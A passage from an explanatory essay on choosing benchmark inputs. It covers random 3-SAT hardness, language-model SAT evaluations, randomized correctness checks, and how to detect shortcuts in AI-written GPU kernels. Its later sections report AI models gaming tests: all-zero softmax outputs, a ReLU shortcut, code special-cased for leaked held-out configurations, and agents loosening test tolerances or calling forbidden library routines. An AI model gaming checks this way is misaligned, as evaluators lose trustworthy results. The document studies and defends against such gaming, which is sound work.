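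*Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem* (Franco and Paull, 1983) showed that the procedure had done well because the random formulas were easy. A program that sets every variable by coin flip, and tries again a fixed number of times if that fails, also solves nearly all of them once n is large.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose each variable is equally likely to appear plain, negated or not at all in a clause. A random guess makes a given variable's literal true with probability 1/3, so the variable fails to help with probability 2/3. The guess fails the whole clause only if all n variables fail to help:

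Pr(a guess fails a clause) = (2/3)^n

For 50 variables this is about 1.6 in a billion. With 500 clauses, the chance that the guess fails any of them is at most 500 times as large, or about one in 1.3 million. The clauses are easy to satisfy because they have 33 literals on average, and one true literal is enough.

The model also produces easy formulas when clauses are shorter. Franco (1984), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems*, analyzed two programs that between them solve nearly every formula for almost any choice of the probability. One guesses variable assignments until it finds one that works. The other reports that there is no solution if it finds an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. With 500 clauses, guessing works well when clauses average more than about 12 literals, and an empty clause is likely when they average fewer than about six. The uncovered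 range in between shrinks to a negligible share of the possible parameter settings as formulas grow.

So Goldberg's theorem was correct, but researchers could learn little about DPLL from it. They still used formulas of this kind, which, according to Cook and Mitchell, were the most popular choice in published experiments until shortly before 1997. Experimenters had started to exclude empty and one-literal clauses, but most still tested in an easy range, where formulas with thousands of variables could take no more than two or three backtracks.

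### The peak near 4.3 clauses per variable

The alternative is to fix the clause length. In random 3-SAT, every clause has exactly three different variables, chosen uniformly, and each is negated with probability 1/2. A guess fails a clause with probability 1/8, however many variables there are. With 50 variables and 213 clauses, a guess satisfies the whole formula about once in 2 trillion tries.

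The difficulty of a random formula depends on its ratio of clauses to variables. Franco remarked in 1984 that random formulas are hardest when about half of them have a solution. In 1991, *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, by Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, reported the same pattern in several NP-complete problems, including coloring the nodes of a graph so that linked nodes differ. Earlier papers had reported that graph coloring was almost always easy. Cheeseman's group explained that most of the random graphs in those papers had too few or too many links to be difficult. Simple preprocessing removed much of what remained, and also reduced the group's own hand-built "hard" graphs to trivial ones.

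In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) measured how much work DPLL needed to solve random 3-SAT formulas with different ratios of clauses to variables. It solved most formulas very quickly below about three clauses per variable and needed only moderately more work above six. In between, the work peaked sharply near 4.3, close to the ratio at which half the formulas have a solution.

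With few clauses, there are many solutions, and almost any search finds one. With many clauses, a search reaches a contradiction after setting a few variables and can rule out many assignments at once. Near the peak, there are few or no solutions but many assignments that satisfy almost every clause, so a search sets many variables before it reaches a contradiction.

A rough calculation puts the change from solvable to unsolvable in about the right place. There are 2^n settings, and each satisfies a formula with cn clauses with probability (7/8)^(cn), so the average number of solutions is

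2^n × (7/8)^(cn)

The expected number of solutions to a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and cn clauses shrinks toward zero as n grows if c is above 5.19. The actual threshold above which large formulas almost never have a solution is lower, at about 4.26, because solutions cluster. At that ratio, formulas with 50 variables have 500 solutions on average, but only about half have any.

Cook and Mitchell cite measurements in which the work of a highly tuned DPLL program grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the peak and as 2^(n/68) at higher ratios. At those rates, adding 400 variables multiplies the work by about 1.5 million near the peak and by about 60 well above it. They also cite a proof that DPLL takes exponential time on almost all random 3-SAT formulas at any fixed ratio high enough that nearly all of them have no solution. The proof is much better evidence of difficulty than any experiment,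 but it covers only DPLL and its relatives.

A program that only looks for solutions can never show that a formula has none, but it can do better on formulas that have one. WalkSAT starts from a random setting of the variables and repeatedly changes one variable in a clause that is still false. It solved about half of a set of formulas with 2,000 variables at a ratio of 4.24. Only about half should have had solutions, so it probably solved most of those that did.

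A sudden change from solvable to unsolvable doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Formulas with two literals per clause have such a boundary, at exactly one clause per variable, even though a fast method exists for solving them. Cheeseman's group had reported no boundary for these formulas, which fit their conjecture, but other researchers soon proved it exists at that ratio.

### Language models near the peak

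Random 3-SAT lets evaluators of language models change a problem's difficulty without changing its form, which most reasoning benchmarks don't allow. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into menu puzzles. Each clause became a person with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes that met at least one of each person's preferences, or report that no such choice existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on easy formulas but fell to about 10% near peak difficulty. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning, did better near the peak than the other models did on easy formulas.

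Hazra and colleagues conclude that the weaker models rely on statistical features of the puzzles. Their best evidence is that these models did better on formulas that a larger share of variable settings solved, while R1's accuracy stayed about the same. A model that partly guesses would show the same trend.

The formulas had at most 10 variables, though, so a program could try all 1,024 settings in an instant, and "hard" here can't mean what it means for DPLL. The 10% also needs a baseline. Many formulas near the peak have no solution. If the figure counts both kinds of formula, a program that always answered "no solution" would score far above 10%, so the weaker models must often offer a menu where none works.

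*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) found that tendency in larger formulas. The study gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 formulas at each ratio. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio. Their accuracy was near 100% at 3.5 and near zero from 5.0 up, so an average over all the formulas would depend mostly on which ratios the tester picked. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but its answers changed much more gradually than the correct ones.

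The ratio of clauses to variables is itself a clue to the answer, like the number of rules in the logic puzzles given to BERT. A program could compute the ratio, answer "satisfiable" below 4.26 and "unsatisfiable" above it, and be right on nearly every formula at 3.5, 5.0 and 5.5 without looking at any literals. Near the peak in difficulty, this program would do little better than guessing at random, so testing there removes the clue as well as making the search hard.

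Zhang and colleagues removed the clue another way. They took formulas without a solution, at ratios from 3.5 to 4.0, and made each one solvable with a single small edit, such as negating a literal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both versions correctly, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on pairs.

GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time, and those may have been on easier formulas. Models not built for long reasoning mostly fell below 20% at 25 variables or more. Independent coin flips would get 25% of the pairs right, so scores below that point to a bias toward one answer as well as an inability to solve the formulas, though the researchers take the results to show a collapse of reasoning.

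The newest model in these two evaluations is GPT-5, from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models. A model that can run programs could also pass the formula to an ordinary solver such as MiniSat, which supplied the correct answers in both studies.

### Lipton's argument for the permanent

Random 3-SAT at the peak is a good test because decades of experiments, and a proof about one family of algorithms, suggest that it is hard. The reason to trust uniform inputs is much stronger for a few problems, because a program that solves most of these inputs can be used to solve every input.

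The best-known example is the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with some signs reversed, but it is easy to compute. Every known exact method for computing the permanent takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

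In 1991, the computer scientist Richard Lipton considered permanents modulo a prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Suppose a program is right on most n × n matrices with entries drawn uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and let A be a matrix on which it might be wrong. Lipton's method finds the permanent of A without ever giving A to the program:

1. Draw a uniformly random matrix R.
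2. Run the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R.
3. Treat the results as points on a curve, q(t) = permanent of A + tR, and work out q(0).

Each product in the permanent has n factors, and each factor has the form a + tr. So q is a polynomial of degree at most n, and n + 1 points determine it. Its value at zero is the permanent of A.

The method works because each matrix given to the program, taken by itself, is uniformly random. Multiplying a uniform remainder by t only shuffles the p possible values, and adding an entry of A shifts them around a circle. The program can't tell whether the tester started from a special matrix or an ordinary one. (The prime has to be larger than n + 1, so that the values of t are all different and none is zero.)

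As a small example with p = 7, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Let R have rows (2, 1) and (5, 3).

| t | Rows of A + tR, modulo 7 | Permanent, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) and (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (5, 4) and (6, 3) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 5) and (4, 6) | 6 |

For a polynomial of degree 2, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 9 − 12 + 6 = 3, the right answer.

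If the program errs on 1% of uniform 20 × 20 matrices, the chance that at least one of the 21 results is wrong is at most 21%. Repeating the procedure with new random matrices and taking the most common answer can make the chance of error as small as desired. Later researchers showed that when the prime is large, a program that is correct on only a small share of matrices can be enough.

For a tester, this rules out shortcuts like always returning the same GCD or always answering "satisfiable". A fast method that worked on 99% of uniformly random matrices would give a fast method for every matrix, however awkwardly structured. Checking for 99% accuracy is easy, because a program with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent random tests.

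The program is guaranteed to be right on every input only when combined with Lipton's correction. On its own, it could be wrong on the identity matrix every time, and uniform tests would almost never catch the error. Nobody knows a similar correction for satisfiability.

### Polynomials and matrix products

A related fact covers any program that computes a polynomial. A polynomial in one variable of degree d, unless it is zero everywhere, is zero at no more than d points. The Schwartz–Zippel bound, which Richard Zippel and Jacob Schwartz published around 1980, extends this to any number of variables. If P is a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and each variable is drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, then

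Pr(P = 0) ≤ d / (number of elements in S)

Suppose a submission and a reference are both polynomials of degree at most 20, and the test draws inputs from a million values. If the polynomials differ, they agree on a random input with probability at most 1 in 50,000, because their difference has at most 20 roots. The probability that they agree on two independent inputs is at most 1 in 2.5 billion.

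The bound requires both programs to compute polynomials. Two different polynomials can't agree on every number from 0 to 1, but ReLU and a program that returns its input agree on all of them and differ on negative numbers. A program with an "if" can also use one formula on the test inputs and another elsewhere, so the bound is useful only for submissions known to consist of additions, subtractions and multiplications.

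A check that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s needs no such condition, because the randomness is in the check and not in the inputs. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Draw a vector r with each entry 0 or 1 at random, then compare

A × (B × r) with C × r

The two sides are always equal if C is right, and differ with probability at least 1/2 if it is wrong. This is because when C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of r's jth entry can make the product of that row of D with r equal zero. A test with twenty independent vectors will therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most one in a million.

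The check is also fast. For matrices with 4,096 rows, computing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the check take about 1 billion. More usefully, the check works for every A and B. A program that exploits some regularity in the test matrices gains nothing unless its product is right, as long as it has to deliver C before the tester draws r.

### What a tolerance takes away

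All of these guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Tests of floating-point kernels need a tolerance, and an incorrect kernel's output can fall within that tolerance far more often than it exactly matches the correct answer.

The Schwartz–Zippel bound limits how often a polynomial is exactly zero, but it doesn't limit how often the value is small. For example, the product of 20 numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is a polynomial of degree 20, and it almost never equals zero when the inputs are drawn from a million values. But a program that always returns zero passes more than 99.99% of the time if the test allows an absolute error of 0.001.

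Freivalds' check weakens in a similar way. If A and B have 4,096 rows and entries uniform from 0 to 1, each entry of the product is about 1,024. Multiplying by r adds up about 2,048 of these entries, for a total of about 2.1 million. A relative tolerance of 0.001 then allows an error of about 2,100. A program could therefore replace an entry of the product with zero and pass, although comparing the entries one by one would catch the error. If the entries of r are drawn from −1 and 1 instead, most of the total cancels, the tolerance typically falls below 100, and the missing 1,024 exceeds it.

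Lipton's argument is weakened most. Remainders wrap around, so adding A to a uniform matrix leaves it uniform. This fails for numbers from 0 to 1, because A + R could contain entries between 1 and 2, which never appear in the test inputs. Computing q(0) also magnifies errors. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the formula multiplies the 21 results by weights as large as 352,716. If each result is off by 0.001, the final answer can be off by about 2,100. These weights cause no problem in exact arithmetic.

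### Generating hard problems with known answers

Scoring a benchmark requires the correct answers. For an NP-hard problem, meaning one at least as hard as satisfiability, a solver may take far too long to label millions of large instances. Many researchers therefore use generators that construct each instance to have a known answer.

Building a random formula around a known solution can leave clues to that solution. The simplest way to make a satisfiable 3-SAT formula is to pick a secret setting of the variables and draw clauses uniformly from those it satisfies. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, note that such formulas tend to be relatively easy to solve. The secret setting rules out one of the eight ways to negate three variables. In the remaining seven, each variable's literal agrees with the secret setting four times and disagrees three times. A program can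 therefore count how often each variable appears plain and negated, and the more common form tends to match the secret setting, more reliably as the number of clauses grows. The researchers avoid this by hiding two opposite settings. Only six patterns satisfy both, and each literal agrees with either setting in exactly three of them, so the counts no longer favor either one.

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, argue that some loss of difficulty is unavoidable. They consider any generator that outputs an instance with its correct yes-or-no label and is efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. They assume that NP ≠ coNP, which for satisfiability means that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short, quickly checkable proof of unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists believe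 this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose the generator outputs a formula labeled "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has the random bits it used can rerun it and check that it produces this formula with this label, so the bits are a short proof that the label is right. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, every one would have a short proof, which contradicts the assumption. So there must be some unsatisfiable formulas it cannot produce.

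By the same reasoning, every instance the generator produces has a short proof of its answer, whether yes or no. Deciding such instances can't be NP-hard under the assumption, so the generator samples an easier problem than its user intended. Yehuda and colleagues also construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of nearly every large instance reveals the label, whichever efficient generator produces it.

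Their experiment used the NP-complete task of deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A theorem prover labeled a small set of pairs of queries, and a program made 99 altered copies of each pair with edits that preserve the label. A neural network trained on 15 million such pairs scored 94.2% on new pairs from the same process. It did much worse on two sets that the prover had labeled directly, although always answering "no" would have scored above 90% on one of them.

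The experiment is a good warning, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the queries in both extra test sets also differed in size from the training queries. One set contained only very small queries, and the other contained queries with 10 conditions. The paper gives the maximum in training as 10 in one place and 8 in another. A network trained only on pairs from the prover might also have done poorly on these sets.

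The theorem implies less than its authors sometimes suggest. They write that a model trained on such data learns only the easier problem, but the proof is about the generator, and a model might learn a method that works beyond its training data. The theorem also doesn't establish how many instances the generator can't produce or how much easier the rest are, and a problem that isn't NP-hard can still be very hard.

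Cook and Mitchell describe a generator that multiplies two large random primes and writes a formula that is true only if its variables spell out the two factors. The generator has the solution, while anyone else has to factor the product. Such a generator could also add a clause that sets one binary digit of the smaller factor, which makes the formula satisfiable if the digit is right and unsatisfiable if it is wrong. A program that always distinguished the two cases could recover the factor digit by digit. The generator is efficient, its labels are correct, and its instances are as hard as factoring. The theorem allows this because few researchers expect factoring to be NP-hard.

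Testers can also drop one of the theorem's conditions. Drawing 3-SAT formulas at the peak is easy if they can be labeled afterward, and MiniSat labeled the 75-variable formulas for the language models without trouble. Solving time grows exponentially, which rules out this approach for huge formulas but still allows a few thousand of moderate size. If the task is to find a solution, a grader can check it without a label, and Yehuda and colleagues exempt reinforcement learning that needs no labels.

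Easier problems can also be useful training data. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a generator that builds formulas with certified labels without using a solver, and matches their structure to that of a chosen benchmark. The generator produced data orders of magnitude faster than solver-based labeling, and networks trained on the data improved. The paper leaves the hidden structure of specialized industrial formulas to future work.

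The theorem also allows for efficient generators that produce formulas fast programs fail to solve. In *Improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, Vereshchagin shows that if fast randomized programs can't solve every problem in NP, then for each fast program meant to decide satisfiability, some efficient generator produces formulas on which the program is wrong almost a third of the time. The generator doesn't have to compute the correct answers, and a different program may need a different generator.

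## How such shortcuts are detected

Few tasks come with a guarantee like Lipton's, so testers usually have to look for shortcuts themselves. The easiest check is to submit a program that always returns the same answer, and the hardest is to prove a program correct on every input.

### Scoring trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a simple answer that a tester scores to see how much of a benchmark it can pass. For numerical outputs, the obvious baselines are zeros, the average output over a few random inputs, and the input returned unchanged. If a task has only a few possible answers, the tester can try the most common answer, or a rule based on something easy to count, such as the ratio of clauses to variables in a formula. The tester can also try one-line formulas, such as n/2 for the sum of n uniform random numbers from 0 to 1.

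A model's score means little unless it is well above the best score a trivial strategy can get. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could reach 40% if all it did was print the entire database, because a few tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026) found in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that a program that returns only zeros passes KernelBench's softmax task. Each row has 393,216 numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so no correct output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. Zero is therefore always within the absolute tolerance of 0.0001.

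Drawing inputs from 0 to 10 would not prevent this, contrary to what they write, because the range is still too narrow. For inputs from 0 to b, the largest output is about b/393,216 when b is larger than a few, so zeros would pass until b reached about 39. Standard normal inputs would work much better, as they do for a narrower softmax.

Baselines reveal only the shortcuts a tester thinks to try. They would not reveal the hinge-loss kernel that pairs labels with the wrong index.

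### Why more draws do not help

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs in D. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%, so the largest failure rate still possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five passed tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%. For a larger number of passed tests n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred passed tests therefore limit the failure rate to about 3%, and the 1,000 random inputs that Li and colleagues used for CUDA-L1 limit it to 0.3%.

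All these limits apply only to D, so they don't cover a program like GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, whose failures all lie outside it.

The calculation also assumes that the program wasn't selected because it passed. If a model submits 100 programs that each fail on 45% of inputs, about five of them will pass five tests by luck. Feedback between attempts makes the problem worse. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, considers a search that tries ten programs in turn on three test configurations. If the search learned only which program was better each time, the tester would need about 530 configurations to guarantee that the winning program's score is inflated by at most a tenth of the possible range. If the search received detailed timings, the tester would need about 67,000.

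Even a bug that inputs from D can trigger may occur too rarely for sampling to find. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* by Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) describes an AI-written kernel for a task that takes the minimum of 16 channels, adds up 64 of these minimums and applies GELU. One of the kernel's loops stops a step early, so it adds up only 32. The minimum of 16 random numbers centered on zero is almost always negative, and the shorter sum typically lies between −10 and −4. GELU maps numbers in this range to almost exactly zero, as it does the more negative correct sums, so the right and wrong sums give nearly the same output. The error exceeds the tolerance of 0.01 only if the shorter sum rises above −2.7. In 400,000 simulated outputs, that sum never rose above −3.7.

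Each input produces 8,192 of these sums, so 400,000 outputs amount to only about 49 draws. But if the sums roughly follow a bell curve, 1,000 draws would probably miss the bug too. Multiplying the inputs by 0.01, as one of Zhang and colleagues' four versions does, would probably expose it in a single draw, because the sums would move toward zero, where GELU isn't flat.

### Changing the inputs and comparing

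Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs in the hope that some will break it. In seeded fuzzing, one starting number determines all the random choices, so a tester can replay any failure exactly. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* used this method to separate its 9 faulty kernels from its 15 correct ones. For each test, its fuzzer:

- picks array sizes from a list that includes awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025
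- fills the arrays with random values
- computes the right answer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds it to the kernel's number format
- compares the outputs, with a fixed absolute tolerance for each operation and format.

The fuzzer ran 30 tests per kernel in each of two formats, and the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

Some faults appear only at certain input sizes. A GPU kernel processes a row in blocks, and if the row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to pad the empty slots. For softmax the padding should be −∞, so that each empty slot adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the sum in the denominator. One faulty kernel pads with 0 instead, so each empty slot adds e⁰ = 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the kernel returns 1/4 for each output instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers leaves no empty slots, so the fault has no effect.

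The other seven faults are weaker evidence against ordinary tests, because most of them are visible at any realistic size. One kernel omits a factor of 0.5 from GELU and so doubles every output. An ordinary test should catch this on its first draw of inputs, yet the paper lists the kernel as passing the standard check. Another kernel uses the wrong slope for negative numbers, an error that a test drawing inputs only from 0 to 1 would miss.

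A companion paper by the same author, Sarkar (2026), *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compares seven ways of choosing inputs on a slightly larger set. The table shows five of them, with 80 tests of faulty kernels and 128 of correct ones in each row:

| Test inputs | Tests of faulty kernels that failed | Tests of correct kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Round sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
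| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, some undefined or infinite values | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, extreme values | 99% | 94% |

Round sizes missed both softmax faults every time. Small sizes did best among the methods that raised no false alarms, but they caught a missing scale factor in an attention kernel in only two of eight tests, compared with four of eight for mixed sizes. The 99% in the last row is almost no evidence that the method detects faults. Sarkar's checker fails any output that contains an undefined value, even if the reference output has the same one. It failed 94% of tests on correct kernels, so it would also fail most tests on faulty ones, whatever the fault.

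Untested shapes and memory layouts also explain why KernelBench overstated correctness by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels produced by Lange and colleagues' system and counted those that pass on random values but fail in other configurations. Zhang and colleagues, who allow a kernel to depend on the tested shape, would accept some of these kernels. The 31 points therefore measure how narrow the tests were, and only partly how many kernels were wrong for their purpose.

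The checklist in the same paper also requires inputs that affect the output. For example, a program that always returns zeros passes a ReLU test that uses only random negative numbers. The checklist's claim that such inputs reveal nothing about ReLU is slightly too strong, because a program that returns its input unchanged would fail the test.

New inputs won't expose a wrong answer if the tolerance is larger than the error. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate tolerance for each input by running the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They set the tolerance to four times the 99th percentile of the differences between the two sets of outputs. On the softmax task, this tolerance would be far smaller than the outputs, so an answer of all zeros would fail.

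But a tolerance based on the reference's own rounding can be too strict. Martínez and Sorensen ran a textbook kernel on a task in which each output is a sum of about a million products, and its outputs differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. They describe the outputs as of order one. But if the inputs were uniform from 0 to 1, as in the softmax task, each output would be about 262,000, and a difference of 53.5 would be a rounding error of 0.02%. The kernel failed KernelBench's check, and it would probably fail KernelAudit's too, because PyTorch adds the products in an order that produces much smaller errors.

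The audit in *KernelAudit* failed 52% to 67% of the kernels accepted by each of six existing checkers, excluding inconclusive results. These figures overstate how often wrong answers get through, because the 716 kernels included deliberately faulty ones and the audit also fails kernels for calling forbidden library routines or distorting the timing. The six checkers also wrongly rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

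Because of its stricter standard, the audit approved a kernel for only 62 of 232 tasks when the researchers used it to choose one kernel per task. Of these kernels, 60 were independently labeled clean, one was labeled unsafe, and one had no label. The six checkers chose kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of their choices were unsafe.

### Holding a configuration back

Gallego tested whether speed gains carry over to configurations that the search never used. The study covered 22 kernel tasks for Apple chips, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 revised a kernel for 10 to 15 rounds, and the system kept each revision that scored better on a few known configurations. The final kernel then ran on one held-out configuration, with a new size, parameter or data distribution.

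In 53 cases the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the known configurations. In 16 of these (30%), it was less than 5% faster on the held-out configuration, or wrong:

- Nine kernels were tuned to the known configurations and slow elsewhere. One by Opus 4.7 was 8.1 times as fast as the original when a parameter was 2, and 10% slower than the original when it was 3.
- Two gave wrong answers.
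- Three used a strategy that suited only the known sizes or data.
- Two had no room to improve, because the held-out configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit.

So the 30% figure is not a rate of cheating, and it is imprecise because it comes from one run per model and task on a single chip.

The case closest to the shortcuts in other benchmarks is a task that adds values to buckets chosen by random numbers. Uniform random numbers spread the work evenly over the buckets. The held-out test used a Zipf distribution, which sends most of the values to a few buckets, so threads have to wait for one another. Gemini's speedup fell from 6.9× to 1.02×, and Opus's fell from 8.4× to 1.18×. Opus's result still counts as a success in the study, so a pass mark of a 5% speedup can hide the loss of nearly the whole gain.

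The check works only if the model can't anticipate the held-out configuration. Three of the task descriptions disclosed it by mistake, and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure from one of these tasks and reran GPT-5.5, the model's held-out speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68×.

A kernel can fail on a new input shape because the shape itself is unsupported. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* therefore runs the original and the optimized kernel on the same new shapes, and records a regression only if the original passes and the optimized one fails.

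### Comparing the speed with the hardware's limit

If a program finishes faster than the hardware could do the work, it has skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong. The minimum time is the larger of the time for the arithmetic and the time for moving the data. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates both for the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100:

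arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations, at 990 trillion per second, take 0.138 milliseconds

memory: 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 100 million bytes, at 3.35 trillion per second, take 0.03 milliseconds

Therefore, no kernel can compute this product by the usual method in less than 0.138 milliseconds. The same calculation would have exposed the ReLU program. Moving its 13 gigabytes takes at least 3.8 milliseconds on an H100, and PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds. A real ReLU kernel can thus be at most about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch, but GPT-5.5's program was measured at 374 times PyTorch's speed.

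The limit can also expose false timings. In early training of CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 programs moved work to a queue that the timer didn't measure. Li and colleagues fixed the timer, and also repeat the measurement on a second GPU when a speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous best. This removes noise but not shortcuts such as returning zeros, which is fast on every GPU.

A kernel that takes a modest shortcut can still run for longer than the minimum time for a correct one. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench accepts a softmax kernel that never writes half of its outputs. A complete softmax kernel must read and write 13 gigabytes in total, the same amount as ReLU. Skipping half the writes saves a quarter of that traffic, which lowers the minimum from 3.8 to 2.9 milliseconds. Unless the faulty kernel uses more than three-quarters of the GPU's memory bandwidth, it takes longer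 than 3.8 milliseconds and passes the timing check. The hinge-loss kernel with the wrong index is even harder to catch this way, since it does as much work as a correct one.

When the reference is slow, a shortcut is even harder to detect by comparing speed with the hardware's limit. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) makes this comparison for each of its kernels for a new AI chip, and separately tracks the versions that contain no test-input shortcut. One kernel became 21.3 times as fast and ended at at least 1.11 times the minimum time, so the original must have taken more than 23 times the minimum. A shortcut could have made that original ten times as fast without coming close to the limit.

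A runtime below the calculated limit justifies reading the code but does not prove a fault. For example, if the tester calculates the limit for a full matrix product, code that correctly uses the simplification for diagonal matrices will seem impossibly fast.

### Reading the code or proving it correct

In Gallego's study, a text search for branches that test a configuration value flagged every kernel that relied on an explicit one. The search can't flag kernels without such a branch. One of these ran at a third of the original speed on the held-out configuration because it used too many registers (a GPU's fastest storage). In another kernel, a constant was wrong by 5 in about 8.6 billion, which few readers would notice. AI judges, like those in Zhang and colleagues' audit, can read more closely, but they also make mistakes.

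Biberstein, Devietti and Naik's system, DIRIGO, checks one output position for all inputs, whereas an ordinary test checks all outputs for one input. It derives the formula each program uses to compute that output, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the two formulas differ. For the kernel that adds up 32 numbers instead of 64, the solver compares the GELU of each sum and can find such an input directly. One position is usually enough because most bugs of this kind affect the whole output. In 218 of 226 kernels with a wrong formula, checking the first position revealed the error.

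DIRIGO found 600 faulty kernels among 6,988 that had passed random tests, 97% of them within two minutes. Of the 600, 226 had wrong formulas and 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by reading memory before another thread had finished writing to it. The 8.6% rate is a poor estimate of how often models make mistakes, because the dataset contains many near-copies. One type of error in three tasks accounts for 135 of the 600.

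The method gave no verdict on 44% of the kernels because it ran out of time or couldn't handle the code. It treats numbers as exact, so it can't find rounding errors, and it excludes programs whose steps depend on input values, such as the running-product kernel that stops at zero. DIRIGO proved 1,646 kernels correct at every output position, but Biberstein and colleagues estimate that the slowest kernels would take up to seven years.

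Martínez and Sorensen argue that AI-written kernels should come with a formal proof of correctness. A kernel could compute softmax properly except when its input contains a particular hidden value, and random tests would almost certainly never include that value. A proof covers every input. They had Claude models write kernels in Kuiper, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof before translating the program into GPU code. For each task, an agent:

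- writes a kernel and runs KernelBench's ordinary tests
- states mathematically what the output should be
- adds proof steps until the verifier accepts them, using error messages that identify the step that failed.

This produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks, but it took considerable human work. People helped build a library of reusable verified parts and reviewed every solution. Most of the kernels are slower than they could be. The agents tried to cheat, for instance by calling PyTorch's own implementation or writing tests with looser tolerances. Someone still has to trust the verifier, the translation, the compiler and the hardware, and check that the mathematical statement describes the intended task.

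Only 14 of the 100 proofs guarantee the exact output. The other 86 show that a kernel would be correct if computers didn't round, but they don't limit the rounding error. GPT-5.5's unstable variance formula could be proved correct in this way, because it is correct in exact arithmetic. A proof also can't reveal a badly designed task, since a program that returns zeros for KernelBench's problem 83 is provably correct.

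### An order of checks for a new benchmark

Suppose a new benchmark includes KernelBench's softmax task, with 4,096 rows of 393,216 uniform numbers and an absolute tolerance of 0.0001. The tester can run the first three checks before any model takes the test:

1. **Compare the outputs with the tolerance.** A typical output is 0.0000025, or about a fortieth of the tolerance, so the test can't distinguish right answers from zeros.
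2. **Score trivial baselines.** Zeros pass, which confirms the problem. The tester lowers the tolerance and scores the baselines again.
3. **Run several correct kernels that add the numbers in different orders.** If any of them fails, the new tolerance is too strict.
4. **Test each submission on changed inputs.** Normally distributed values and rows of awkward length are good choices here. The reference runs on the same inputs, in case it fails too.
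5. **Compare the running times with the hardware's limit.** Any kernel that takes less than 3.8 milliseconds on an H100 needs a closer look.
6. **Run the best submissions once on a held-out configuration.** The tester measures speed as well as correctness and doesn't pass the result back to the model. Once a model has seen the result, the next round needs a new configuration.
7. **Read the fastest programs, and prove them correct if the result matters enough.** The fastest ones come first because a shortcut there distorts the average most. But the hinge-loss kernel's 8.3× would not have stood out beside a 374×, so the tester should also read a random sample of the rest.

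## How to choose test inputs that resist them

A tester can rule out many shortcuts by choosing better inputs while designing the benchmark. Each improvement has a drawback, such as extra work, less realistic inputs or the rejection of some correct programs.

### Rules for drawing inputs

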